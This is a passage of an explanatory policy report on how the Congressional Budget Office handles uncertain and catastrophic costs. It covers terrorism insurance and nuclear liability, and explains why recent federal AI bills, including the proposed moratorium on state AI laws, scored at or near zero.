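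People who had worked in government told Manski that legislators would not accept ranges. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, expected Congress to be highly displeased. According to a story Manski repeats, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Auerbach thought ranges should help policymakers, but he questioned how well legislators without statistical training would understand a confidence interval.

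When he wrote the column, Manski knew of no systematic research on how policymakers handle uncertainty, only anecdotes like these. He pointed out that British officials already published ranges. Since 1996 the Bank of England had shown its inflation forecasts as a fan chart, a graph with shaded bands for more and less likely outcomes. British departments also had to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. The British examples show that officials can publish ranges without causing a crisis, but they don't show that legislators make better decisions when given ranges.

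Legislators may also quote only the end of a range that helps their side. In 2025, Congress exempted more drugs for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs, from Medicare price negotiation. CBO first estimated the ten-year cost at $4.9 billion, then raised the estimate to $8.8 billion. Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B* also reports two alternative estimates from CBO. The cost would be $10.9 billion if every formulation of a drug became subject to negotiation in the same year, and $6.7 billion if Medicare's administrators treated some formulations as separate drugs.

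*New CBO Report Trump's Big Ugly Bill Includes $8.8 Billion Handout*, by House Ways and Means Committee Democrats who opposed the exemption, puts its cost at $8.8 billion, "possibly up to $10.9 billion", and omits the lower figure from that sentence. But politicians can use a single number selectively too. CBO had published both alternatives, so the exemption's supporters could answer with the lower one.

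Legislators may learn little from a range unless they know how likely each bound is. In the veterans' hospitals example, the bill could cost anything from zero to $1 billion. A reader who saw only those figures might guess about $500 million, although the expected value was $61.5 million. The range would also be the same whether the $1 billion case had a 5 percent or a 1 percent chance.

Without probabilities, analysts also have no clear rule for where a range should end. If they include every outcome they can imagine, the ranges for most bills on new technologies will be too wide to use, but if they drop the least likely outcomes, they may leave out the losses that legislators most need to know about. And analysts can only vary the assumptions they think of. In 2022, they could have tried faster sales of electric cars, but they might not have thought of the IRS's decision on leased cars.

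The orphan-drug estimate avoids part of this difficulty because CBO explained what would have to happen for each figure to be right. Legislators could see what the administrators decided and know which figure applied. This approach suits bills whose cost depends on a few decisions that analysts can name in advance. It would help much less with an unforeseen AI accident.

### Where CBO already gives ranges and probabilities

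CBO often uses ranges outside its cost estimates. During the government shutdown of October 2025, it estimated how the economy would be affected if the shutdown lasted four, six or eight weeks. CBO put the permanent loss of output at $7 billion to $14 billion, depending on the length. It did not need to assign probabilities to the three cases, because everyone would soon know how long the shutdown had lasted.

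In January 2026, CBO also said it expected to provide a range by late spring for the effects of H.R. 4299, a bill on Medicare drug payments. Medicare is due to start using negotiated prices in 2028 for drugs covered under Part B, mostly drugs that doctors give to patients. Under current law, these prices will also determine how much Medicare pays the doctors. The bill would instead base those payments on a drug's average sales price and have manufacturers pay the government a rebate. CBO had little experience to work from, because negotiated prices had only just taken effect in Part D and had not yet reached Part B.

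CBO can go further for the economy as a whole and estimate probabilities. In February 2026 it published the code for a simulation model that it uses to measure the uncertainty in its forecasts of unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Such a model can supply the probabilities for a fan chart. Analysts have decades of data on these quantities, but they would have to rely mostly on judgement for a technology that reached the market last year.

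The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, has proposed making CBO publish confidence intervals with its cost estimates, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*. It has also proposed requiring a new vote on some programmes if their costs exceed CBO's estimate by a certain percentage. Programmes with their own trust funds, such as Social Security and Medicare, would be exempt. Such a rule could have brought an uncapped subsidy back to Congress while its costs were still rising, if the rule covered tax credits as well as spending.

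### The Cost Estimate Clarity Act

A newer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cost Estimate Clarity Act* (2026), or H.R. 8570, would make CBO explain a different weakness in its scores, which comes from the assumptions that the law makes CBO use in its baseline. One such assumption lets a bill extending an expiring programme score as zero. H.R. 8570 does not mention ranges or probabilities.

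The bill would require CBO to describe the effect of these assumptions in every cost estimate, "to the greatest extent practicable". CBO would say which assumption had changed the score and estimate how much the legislation being scored would cost without it. It would also have to explain any case in which the assumptions made a programme appear to cost nothing, or less than the government's expected spending on it.

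In January 2026, CBO told Representative Ben Cline, who later introduced the bill, that the required assumptions about direct spending and revenues added $3.1 trillion to projected deficits from 2026 to 2035. Federal food aid accounted for $1.1 trillion of the spending that CBO had to assume would continue. CBO also said that it typically gives the cost without these assumptions when a bill affects such a programme, so the act would partly make an existing practice a legal requirement.

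The act would help legislators recognise a zero score that comes from the baseline, but it would not address a zero that CBO gives because it cannot estimate a new technology's effects. Removing the baseline assumptions would not supply the missing evidence.

Cline introduced the bill on April 29, 2026, and the House referred it to the Rules and Budget Committees the same day. LegiScan's tracking page, *Cost Estimate Clarity Act* (2026), listed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

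## How can an office price a catastrophe that has hardly any precedent?

CBO has sometimes estimated the cost of a disaster with almost no precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers sharply cut back the terrorism cover they sold to businesses. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which required insurers to offer the cover and committed the government to sharing their losses from a large attack. The government charged nothing in advance for this commitment. In 2014, when the programme had still paid no claims, a Senate committee approved a bill to extend it for seven years.

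In its cost estimate *S. 2244 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014), CBO wrote that there was "no reliable way to predict" how much insured damage terrorists might cause in any year. It also estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $460 million over ten years.

### An expected loss from expert opinion

The analysts began by talking to insurance actuaries and reviewing the models that insurers used to set terrorism premiums. State regulators generally require insurers to base such premiums on a widely accepted model of expected losses, so the insurers already had to justify their figures.

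Terrorism models resemble the ones for hurricanes and earthquakes. A modeller estimates which places could suffer damage, what the damage would cost at each level of severity, and how often each event would happen. Insurers have records of many past hurricanes, but for terrorism they relied largely on experts' opinions about which targets terrorists might choose and what they were capable of, along with information about failed attempts.

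From this material, CBO estimated an expected insured loss of about $2.1 billion a year. About $650 million of that was for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks. Few policies covered such attacks, but insurers can't exclude them from workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work. CBO thought losses in most years would be far below $2.1 billion, and quite possibly zero. It assumed that attacks on the scale of September 11, which cost insurers about $44 billion in 2014 dollars, would happen very rarely, if at all.

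The $2.1 billion is therefore an average based on experts' personal probabilities, which changed over time. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* explains that CBO's estimates of expected losses had fallen since 2007, in line with those of some commercial modellers. In 2007 CBO expected a seven-year extension to require $7.7 billion in federal spending, almost twice its figure for the 2014 bill.

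### How $4 billion of payments became a saving

CBO estimated federal payments by applying the bill's terms to insured losses. The government would pay nothing unless the insured losses from an attack exceeded $100 million. Each insurer would then pay a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. Above the deductible, the government would pay 85 percent of the losses at first and 80 percent by 2020. It would pay nothing towards losses above $100 billion.

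The deductibles were hard to predict because they depended on which insurers an attack affected. CBO considered a range of cases, from a few insurers with small deductibles to several with large ones. It estimated federal payments of $4.0 billion over the seven years of cover, or about $570 million a year. Expected insured losses over the same period come to about $14.7 billion, so the government would pay a little over a quarter of them.

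The bill also told the Treasury to recover its payments after an attack through a surcharge on everyone who bought commercial property and casualty insurance. For all but the largest attacks, the surcharge would raise 135.5 percent of what the government had paid. The extra 35.5 percent made up for a standard adjustment in revenue estimates. When businesses pay a surcharge, they have less income to tax, so CBO assumed that the government would lose about 26 cents of income and payroll tax for every dollar it collected. At the 26.2 percent that CBO used for 2024, the two cancel out:

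1.355 × (1 − 0.262) = 1.00

| Step in the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected federal payments for seven years of cover | $4.0 billion |
| Part of those payments made by the end of 2024 | $3.5 billion |
| Surcharges collected by the end of 2024 | $5.4 billion |
| Surcharges minus the lost income and payroll tax | $4.0 billion |
| Effect on the deficit, 2015–2024 | −$460 million |
| Payments made after 2024 | $460 million |
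| Effect on the deficit over the whole programme | About zero |

The $460 million saving came entirely from timing. Insurance claims take years to settle, so some payments would fall after 2024, but the bill required the Treasury to collect all the surcharges by then. CBO estimated that the programme would have no net effect over its full term. CBO explains in its work on insurance markets that the government budgets for federal insurance on a cash basis, counting money when it comes in or goes out, so the ten-year figure still showed a saving.

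In December 2014 the House passed a different version of the bill, with six years of cover and a surcharge rate of 140 percent. CBO showed how much the score depended on the surcharge:

| Surcharge terms | Effect on the deficit, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|
| 140 percent, collected by 2024 (as in the bill) | −$450 million |
| 100 percent, collected by 2024 | About +$900 million |
| 140 percent, collected over the ten years after an attack | About +$550 million |

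The chance of an attack is the same in all three rows. A legislator who saw only the score could not tell whether the bill saved money because the risk was small or because of when the surcharges were due.

### The losses that stay with the Treasury

The Treasury had to recover its payments only up to a limit, the industry retention amount, which would rise to $37.5 billion under the Senate committee's bill. CBO expected the Treasury not to seek anything above that limit and not to charge interest. Suppose that an attack in 2021 had caused $60 billion in insured losses, and that the insurers' deductibles came to $10 billion:

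federal payment = 80% × ($60 billion − $10 billion) = $40 billion

insurers' own payments = $60 billion − $40 billion = $20 billion

required recovery, after the tax adjustment = $37.5 billion − $20 billion = $17.5 billion

loss left with the Treasury = $40 billion − $17.5 billion = $22.5 billion

The last figure is the amount by which the insured loss exceeds $37.5 billion. This holds for any deductible, as long as the insurers' own payments stay below the limit. An attack that caused $100 billion in insured losses would have left the Treasury to cover $62.5 billion.

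Officials have considered losses this large and larger. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists three hypothetical attacks in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The New York attack would cause total losses of $95.4 billion, and the Chicago and San Francisco attacks would cause about $40 billion each.

These rare losses had almost no effect on the 2014 score. The expected surcharges were almost exactly 135.5 percent of the expected payments, so attacks too large for full recovery must have added very little to the average. If a $62.5 billion shortfall had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, it would add about $44 million to the expected cost over seven years. A 1 in 1,000 chance would add about $440 million, nearly enough to cancel the ten-year saving. CBO published the average without the probabilities behind it, so legislators could not see how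 close the estimate was to either case. In 2007, CBO gave the largest attacks enough weight to produce a net cost of about $1 billion.

Congress let the programme lapse at the end of 2014, later revived it, and then extended it through 2027. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa 2020), a working paper on CBO's methods, reported that the programme was still expected to produce net savings, because the surcharges would more than recover the payments unless an attack was exceptionally large. It also warned that the government bears the risk of catastrophic losses and might not impose the surcharges as the law specifies. The surcharges have never been tested, and after a huge attack in a weak economy, policymakers might hesitate to tax every business with commercial insurance. GAO calls this an implicit exposure, a cost the government may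 take on although the law does not require it to.

The main features remain in place. The government now shares losses only above $200 million, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, and must recover 140 percent of most payments. In 2026 both chambers of Congress passed another seven-year extension. When the Senate acted in late September, the two chambers still had to settle differences over some thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

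### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay after a reactor accident. In the 2000s, a plant's owner had to buy about $300 million of private insurance, and the owners of all US plants would share any further damages up to a total of about $10 billion. The act required Congress to decide who would pay for damages above that limit.

When a Senate committee approved an extension of the Price-Anderson Act in 2005, CBO estimated that it would have no direct effect on the federal budget. CBO's *S. 865 Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 2005* (2005) gives the main reason, which is that any federal payment after an accident would need another law. CBO's *H.R. 2983 Price-Anderson Reauthorization Act of 2001* (2001) had reached the same result for the same reason. Neither estimate depended on the probability of an accident at a power plant.

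The act treats contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites differently, because the department reimburses them for damage claims. The department had paid $108 million over the 13 years before the 2001 estimate, for activities dating as far back as the 1950s. The 2001 bill would have raised the limit for these contractors from about $9 billion to $10 billion. CBO thought the increase was unlikely to change what the government owed.

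CBO did consider probability, without putting a number on it, when it assessed costs to the industry. After a serious accident, a plant owner could owe up to $10 million a year, which the 2001 bill would have raised to $15 million. CBO concluded that the cost to companies would not be substantial over the next five years, because an accident that exceeded the private insurance was so unlikely. But the United States had about a hundred reactors, so after such an accident the increase could have cost their owners about $500 million in a single year, above the $113 million threshold for reporting a costly mandate on private companies.

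A few years later CBO did put numbers on the risk. *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 study of nuclear power, estimated how much the liability limit saved the owners of a new plant. For the chance of a deadly accident, CBO used a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of the Surry plant in Virginia. For injuries and property damage, it used a Department of Energy model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It concluded that an accident causing $500 billion in damages would happen about three times in 100 million years, and that the liability limit was a subsidy worth about $600,000 per reactor a year.

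The published figures are inconsistent. Three accidents in 100 million years, at $500 billion each, give an expected cost of $15,000 a year. Accidents would have to be 40 times as frequent to produce the published $600,000. CBO warned readers not to treat its result as a precise estimate, and the error would not change its conclusion that the subsidy is small. Even $6 million a year would add only about 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant. But few legislators would have noticed the mismatch, and nobody could have found it by comparing the estimate with the accident record.

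At $600,000 each, a hundred reactors would receive a subsidy of $60 million a year. The subsidy is not in itself a federal cost, because without a new law the victims might bear the damage above the limit. Critics of the act call the limit an unjustified subsidy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2024 Congress extended the act's coverage of new reactors to the end of 2065.

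### Expected cost and fair value

The fair-value method, which CBO applied to the caps on student-loan rates, adds a price for bearing risk to the expected cost. Sastry and Sheiner (2015), in *Credit Scoring*, explain the idea with a coin toss that pays either $50 or $150. The average is $100, but someone might be just as happy with a certain $90, giving up $10 to avoid the risk. If a million people tossed their own coins and shared the winnings, each would get almost exactly $100 and the risk would disappear. Investors therefore demand extra only for risks they cannot spread in this way, such as the risk that loans will go bad in a recession, when nearly everyone is short of money.

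The choice of method can turn a gain into a loss. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, CBO converts expected payments on federal loans into today's money using interest rates on Treasury securities. For student loans made from 2015 to 2024, that method showed a gain of $135 billion, while fair-value accounting, which uses the higher rates that private lenders would charge, showed a loss of $88 billion.

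CBO prefers fair value because, it argues, the official method makes loans look cheaper than other spending that costs taxpayers just as much. Some supporters point out that under the official method, the government could buy almost any private asset at its market price and immediately claim a profit. The Office of Management and Budget objects that adding a charge for risk only to loans would bias decisions against them. Unemployment benefits, for example, also cost the most in recessions but carry no such charge. Other opponents say the government bears risk more cheaply than investors do because it can borrow in a bad year and raise taxes later.

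Some also argue that a budget should record only the money the government pays and receives. Sastry and Sheiner reply that nobody knows those amounts in advance, so any score has to summarize a range of possible outcomes. Using the average assumes that the government doesn't mind risk, which is also a judgement. The House passed bills in 2012 and 2014 to make fair value the official method for loans, but the Senate did not pass them. The objection about consistency is a good reason to keep fair value out of official scores until budget offices can apply it to more than loans, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the information legislators receive with the score.

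For terrorism insurance, fair value would probably show a higher cost than expected value, since a huge attack could damage the whole economy. But to calculate it, analysts need a market price and rough agreement on the odds of an attack, and there is hardly a market for insuring against the worst attacks. In 2015 CBO found that private reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks was largely unavailable, because companies had little basis for estimating the risk. It suggested that the government could get some idea of the price by buying private reinsurance for part of its exposure, as Australia's programme does.

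### Disasters without a law behind them

CBO could score terrorism insurance because the law committed the government to pay and defined what would trigger a payment. Insurers also had models that they already used to set prices, and the $100 billion cap let analysts leave out the largest losses, whose probabilities they knew least about. The government's loss is also capped when it guarantees loans to build nuclear plants. CBO's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* concludes that the risk of a serious accident adds little to the cost of the guarantees, because an accident is unlikely and the government can never owe more than the debt. For damage above the Price-Anderson limit, CBO had a model of sorts but no federal promise to pay, so the score was zero.

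Most disaster aid that Congress might give in future has no score because, as Sastry and Sheiner note, CBO does not assume future legislation when it scores a proposal. After September 11 there were demands for federal help with uninsured losses, and CBO expected more after another attack. But its figures for the 2014 terrorism insurance bill left out any effect on disaster relief. When the programme lapsed, CBO's budget projections did not change, although CBO thought that taxpayers now faced less risk from insured losses and would probably face calls to help businesses without insurance.

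CBO has a good reason to exclude such aid, since analysts would otherwise have to guess how generous a future Congress would be and charge a bill with spending that it does not authorise. But this practice gives legislators an incentive to avoid writing promises of aid into law. A formal programme adds billions of dollars of spending to the score, which its sponsors have to offset with surcharges or savings, while a general expectation that Congress will rescue the victims adds nothing.

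The practice also keeps the benefits of prevention out of the score. The 2001 nuclear bill required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study threats to nuclear plants and write stricter security rules. CBO estimated that this work would cost about $10 million, nearly all of which the commission would recover in fees from the industry. CBO counted no savings from a lower chance of a successful attack.

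A bill that makes a disaster more or less likely can change the spending CBO expects when a law already promises payments, as Medicare does for the treatment of older people. The score would reflect that change only if CBO's analysts could estimate its size. An AI bill could create such a promise by setting up a compensation fund. Without such a promise, CBO would usually give a bill the same score whether it doubled or halved the chance of a serious AI accident.

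## Why do federal AI bills score at or near zero?

In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would have issued standards for testing AI systems. The bill would have required organisations with "critical-impact" systems to certify that they met those standards, online platforms to disclose AI-generated content, and some companies to report to the department on how they managed risk. Companies that broke the rules when deploying an AI system could have faced civil penalties.

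CBO scored the bill that December in CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), a table of bills from the committee. Its entries for S. 3312 were:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direct spending, 2025–2034 | 0 |
| Revenues, 2025–2034 | Between zero and $500,000 |
| Spending subject to appropriation, 2025–2029 | Not estimated |
| Do pay-as-you-go procedures apply? | Yes |
| Mandates | Yes |

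The bill's score of zero covers only direct spending. The bill gave agencies new work but no money they could spend until Congress appropriated it. A senator who read only the first two lines of the estimate might have missed this and concluded that the bill would cost almost nothing.

The revenue would have come from civil penalties, and CBO expected it to be insignificant. It was still enough to bring the bill under the pay-as-you-go rules. The agencies' costs and the companies' testing costs did not affect whether those rules applied.

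CBO did not estimate what the agencies would need, although the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security would have had to write and update plans for overseeing AI systems. "Not estimated" doesn't mean that CBO could not have produced a figure. It also gave no estimate on that line for an orbital debris bill that authorised $150 million, but it estimated $22 million over five years for a heat illness bill that authorised $5 million a year. CBO published the table less than a month before that Congress ended, so its analysts may have run short of time.

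CBO expected the disclosure and reporting duties to add little to companies' costs. The testing standards did not exist yet, so CBO wrote that it "cannot determine" whether they would cost companies more than $200 million, the level at which the law treats a private mandate as costly. The total would depend on how many organisations the standards covered and how much testing they required. For example, if 400 organisations had to certify their systems, the total would exceed $200 million if the average cost was more than $500,000.

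### Kinds of zero

A zero or a blank in CBO's scores of AI bills can have several causes:

| Cause | What CBO prints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The bill doesn't change direct spending or revenue | 0 | H.R. 9466, on voluntary AI guidelines |
| The change is too small to print | An asterisk, or "between zero and $500,000" | Penalties under S. 3312 |
| Congress would have to vote the money later | 0 for direct spending, with any estimated cost on a separate line | H.R. 5351, on AI education |
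| CBO has not worked out the cost | "Not estimated" | Agencies' oversight work under S. 3312 |
| An agency may choose not to use a power | No special mark, because CBO predicts how much the agency will use it | Pilot programmes for buying AI in S. 4495 |
| The effect falls outside the federal budget | Nothing, unless the bill imposes a mandate | Companies' losses from the security incidents that H.R. 9720 addresses |
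| CBO lacks the facts for an estimate | "Cannot determine", in the text | Testing costs under S. 3312 |

One bill can contain several of these, as S. 3312 did. The December 2024 table lists six other bills that were mainly about AI, and all six have identical entries even though the bills differ: no direct spending, no revenue, no estimate of spending subject to appropriation, and no mandates. One would have set up a programme to test AI systems for vulnerabilities. Another would have paid for a campaign to tell the public about AI's risks and benefits. A third would have authorised $5 million for grants to host meetings on AI standards. CBO mentioned the $5 million in its description of the bill but left the cost line blank.

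An asterisk can stand for a saving as well as a cost. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, in the same table, would have banned publishing intimate images without consent. CBO expected it to bring in small amounts from fines. Criminal fines go into a fund for crime victims, which the government can spend without a further appropriation, so the bill would have raised both revenue and direct spending by less than $500,000.

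### Duties on companies and states

CBO reports a law's cost to companies only in its statement on mandates. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act defines a mandate as an enforceable duty and sets annual cost thresholds, in 1996 dollars, of $50 million for duties on state, local and tribal governments and $100 million for duties on the private sector. By 2025 inflation had raised them to $103 million and $206 million, according to CBO (2025). A mandate exceeds its threshold if its direct cost is above that amount in any of its first five years.

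Congress left several kinds of rule out of the definition of a mandate. Duties that come with joining a voluntary federal programme are not mandates, and conditions of federal aid generally aren't either. Tighter conditions on large benefit programmes that states help run can count if the states cannot reduce their other duties under the programme. The Act also exempts some subjects, including national security and laws against discrimination. A bill that banned employers from using AI hiring tools that discriminate by race or sex might therefore get no estimate of its cost to employers.

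The exclusion for voluntary programmes explains why the VET Artificial Intelligence Act, another bill in the December 2024 table, contained no mandate while S. 3312 did. Both bills concerned the evaluation of AI systems, but the VET Act would have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, to write voluntary guidelines. S. 3312 would have made compliance compulsory for some organisations. Voluntary guidelines can become hard to avoid if insurers or large customers insist on them. Companies would then pay for testing, but CBO would not count that spending as the cost of a mandate.

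It is not always easy to predict from a bill's contents whether CBO will find a mandate. CBO found none in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and gave no reason, even though the bill would have required online platforms to remove images immediately when a victim asked.

The Senate could have taken up S. 3312 as usual once CBO had explained why it could not estimate the bill's private costs. The Act's point of order against costly mandates covers only mandates on state, local, and tribal governments, so even an estimate of $2 billion in private costs would not have blocked the bill. If S. 3312 had required state hospitals to certify their systems, the lack of an estimate could have held it up.

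### What the larger figures measure

Four AI bills that House committees approved show where CBO's figures for spending subject to appropriation come from:

| Bill | Main purpose | Basis of the estimate | Cost over about five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9466 (2024) | Voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI | One employee at $270,000 a year | $1 million |
| H.R. 9720 (2024) | Tracking of AI security flaws and incidents | Three employees at $250,000 each | $3 million |
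| H.R. 8283 (2026) | Action against foreign groups that copy US AI models | Five employees plus operating expenses | $35 million |
| H.R. 5351 (2026) | Scholarships, research and training in AI education | Authorisation of about $1.1 billion a year | $2.8 billion |

The smallest estimate is simple. In CBO's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024), the agency multiplied one salary by the years of work and allowed for inflation. The method in CBO's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) was the same. NIST would have had to decide which weaknesses in AI systems its existing database of software flaws could not handle, and to design a way for companies to report serious incidents voluntarily. CBO looked at similar work and expected NIST to need three people:

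3 × $250,000 = $750,000 a year

After a small amount in 2025, four years at that rate come to $3 million.

CBO didn't need to know how often AI security incidents happen or how much damage they do to score the bill. The score would still be $3 million if incidents were ten times as costly as expected, but it would be about $6 million if NIST needed six people.

CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) bases its estimate on the cost of similar programmes that share information about threats. Under the bill, federal agencies would identify foreign groups that illicitly gained access to the technical details of American AI models to copy or improve on them, and the Department of Commerce would warn the models' owners. The estimate is $7 million a year with five employees, or $1.4 million per employee, so most of the money must be for other expenses, such as the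 online platforms for sharing the warnings.

The bill would also have put export controls and sanctions on the foreign groups. CBO expected a few more people to pay penalties, which would reduce deficits by less than $500,000 over about ten years. It treated the income American businesses would lose from banned deals as the cost of a private-sector mandate. CBO put that cost well below the 2026 threshold of $214 million because the bill would affect few people or companies. It did not estimate what a stolen model might be worth to its owner or to a foreign rival, and neither amount would normally count as federal spending or revenue.

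H.R. 5351 got a much larger estimate because it would explicitly authorise $1.055 billion a year for the National Science Foundation from 2027 to 2031, or about $5.3 billion in all. CBO assumed that Congress would provide the whole amount. Based on the foundation's spending on similar programmes, it estimated that $2.8 billion would be spent by 2031 and another $2.1 billion later. That totals $4.9 billion, so CBO apparently expected some of the money to go unspent.

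The $2.8 billion estimate for AI education is more than 900 times the one for AI security incidents. The ratio reflects the size of the two federal programmes and doesn't measure the relative importance of the problems. Even the education estimate shows zero direct spending.

### "May" and "shall"

Bills often say that an agency "may" act, which leaves the choice to the agency, or that it "shall" act, which makes it a duty. Some state fiscal offices have labels for optional costs, but CBO's estimates of AI bills have none. CBO predicts how much an agency will use an optional power, much as it predicted how many states would accept the optional Medicaid expansion.

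S. 4495, the PREPARED for AI Act of 2024, would have required agencies to assess the safety of the AI systems they used and write new rules for buying them. It would also have let agencies use two pilot programmes, one for testing and buying commercial technology in stages and one for research and prototypes. The bill limited each contract to $25 million in the first programme and $10 million in the second.

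CBO's estimate appears in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment* (2024). CBO expected agencies to need two years to update their procedures. It then assumed one new contract a year in each programme, at the legal maximum:

| Provision | Authorised amount, 2025–2029 | Estimated spending, 2025–2029 |
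|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology programme (optional) | 3 × $25 million = $75 million | $55 million |
| Research and prototype programme (optional) | 3 × $10 million = $30 million | $22 million |
| New policies and reports (required) | $9 million | $9 million |
| Total | $114 million | $86 million |

Almost 90 percent of the estimated cost came from powers that agencies could have ignored. The duties accounted for only $9 million.

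The cost of the optional part could also have been far from $77 million. The bill limited the size of a contract, but the estimate mentions no limit on the number of contracts, and CBO didn't explain why it expected one a year. If five agencies had each signed one commercial technology contract a year, the same method would have given $275 million for that programme instead of $55 million. If no agency had signed any, the programme would have cost nothing.

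A bill that requires an agency to act can score at or near zero, as the 2019 bill on health care in tribal jails did. Whether a bill says "may" or "shall" affects CBO's prediction of what the agency will do, but doesn't by itself determine the score.

Some of the cost of S. 4495 would also have fallen on agencies funded by fees and sales, whose spending counts as direct spending. CBO estimated the net change at less than $500,000 over ten years because most of these agencies can adjust what they collect when their costs change.

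The committee's report describes several cases in which automated systems had hurt people. In one, an AI tool for assessing addiction had wrongly denied painkillers to patients in severe pain with no history of drug abuse. In another, faulty machine translation had led an immigration court to wrongly refuse asylum to an Afghan refugee. The bill's safeguards were meant to prevent such harm, but the cost table has no entry for it. The committee itself concluded that the bill would have "no regulatory impact" and agreed with CBO that it contained no mandates.

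### The plan to suspend state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress needed an AI provision to affect the budget. House Republicans wanted to stop states and local governments from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They put the ban, usually called the moratorium, into H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while opponents of an ordinary bill can usually force its supporters to find 60 votes.

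The Senate limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Under the Byrd rule, each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object to a provision that breaks the rule, and it takes 60 votes to overturn a ruling against the provision. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, reviews the text beforehand, and the majority party usually removes whatever she rejects.

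A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget. Axios (2025) reported that the House put this moratorium in the same section as $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernise its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. The final House text exempted laws that carry criminal penalties, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the House passed H.R. 1 in May by 215 votes to 214, with the moratorium included.

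Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told reporters that he did not know whether the moratorium would pass the Byrd rule (Fortune, 2025). The legal scholar Gabriel Weil was sure that it would not. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), he conceded that state AI laws might change what federal agencies pay for AI products, but he thought such effects too remote to count. The rule also allows a provision with no budget effect of its own if it is a necessary condition of a provision that has one. Weil found it implausible that the moratorium met this test, which would mean that the Department of Commerce could not buy new computers unless states stopped enforcing their AI laws.

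He pointed to a decision from 2021, when Democrats tried to raise the minimum wage through reconciliation. CBO had estimated that a higher wage would substantially affect the budget by changing federal pay, tax revenue and spending on benefits. The parliamentarian still called these effects incidental to a broad change in labour policy. A CBO score above zero was necessary for reconciliation but might not be enough.

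In June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, rewrote the provision so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to get money from a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, to which the bill would add $500 million. Inside Global Tech (2025) explained that this link to federal spending made the parliamentarian more likely to allow the provision. The parliamentarian cleared the new text on June 21. According to Axios (2025), it survived because CBO now estimated that parts of the section would have a small budget effect. The new text also included $25 million for agreements to buy AI infrastructure, and Axios' sources thought this had helped.

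Weil's forecast applied to the House text, and the Senate could proceed without the parliamentarian accepting that text. The Senate's change also shows that the required budget effect has little to do with a policy's importance. The provision would have added the same $500 million in new spending whether it suspended state laws for five years or for fifty.

Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, but Democrats feared it could reach the whole $42 billion broadband programme. The parliamentarian reopened her review, and Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported on June 27 that the text could stay only if it clearly did not affect the existing funding.

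The next day, CBO published its estimate of the Senate's version of H.R. 1. It gave one total for everything from the Commerce Committee, a $43.5 billion reduction in deficits over ten years, so readers could not isolate the effect of the AI provision. CBO found that the bill's mandates would exceed both thresholds. The largest mandates on states concerned the cost of food aid, the largest on the private sector concerned import duties and immigration fees, and CBO did not mention AI.

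The rewriting probably changed how the moratorium fit the definition of a mandate. The House version would have ordered states not to enforce their AI laws, which resembles an enforceable duty. The Senate version would have made non-enforcement a condition of federal aid, and the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act generally excludes such conditions. Either way, a state spends little or nothing by not enforcing a law, so the direct cost would have been small however much the law protected residents.

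Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium, agreed on a final compromise. The moratorium would have lasted five years and spared some laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. The deal failed, and the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill. The House passed the Senate's version on July 3 without trying to restore the moratorium, according to McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that state governments would keep setting a meaningful part of American AI policy for the time being.

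### The AI bills of 2026

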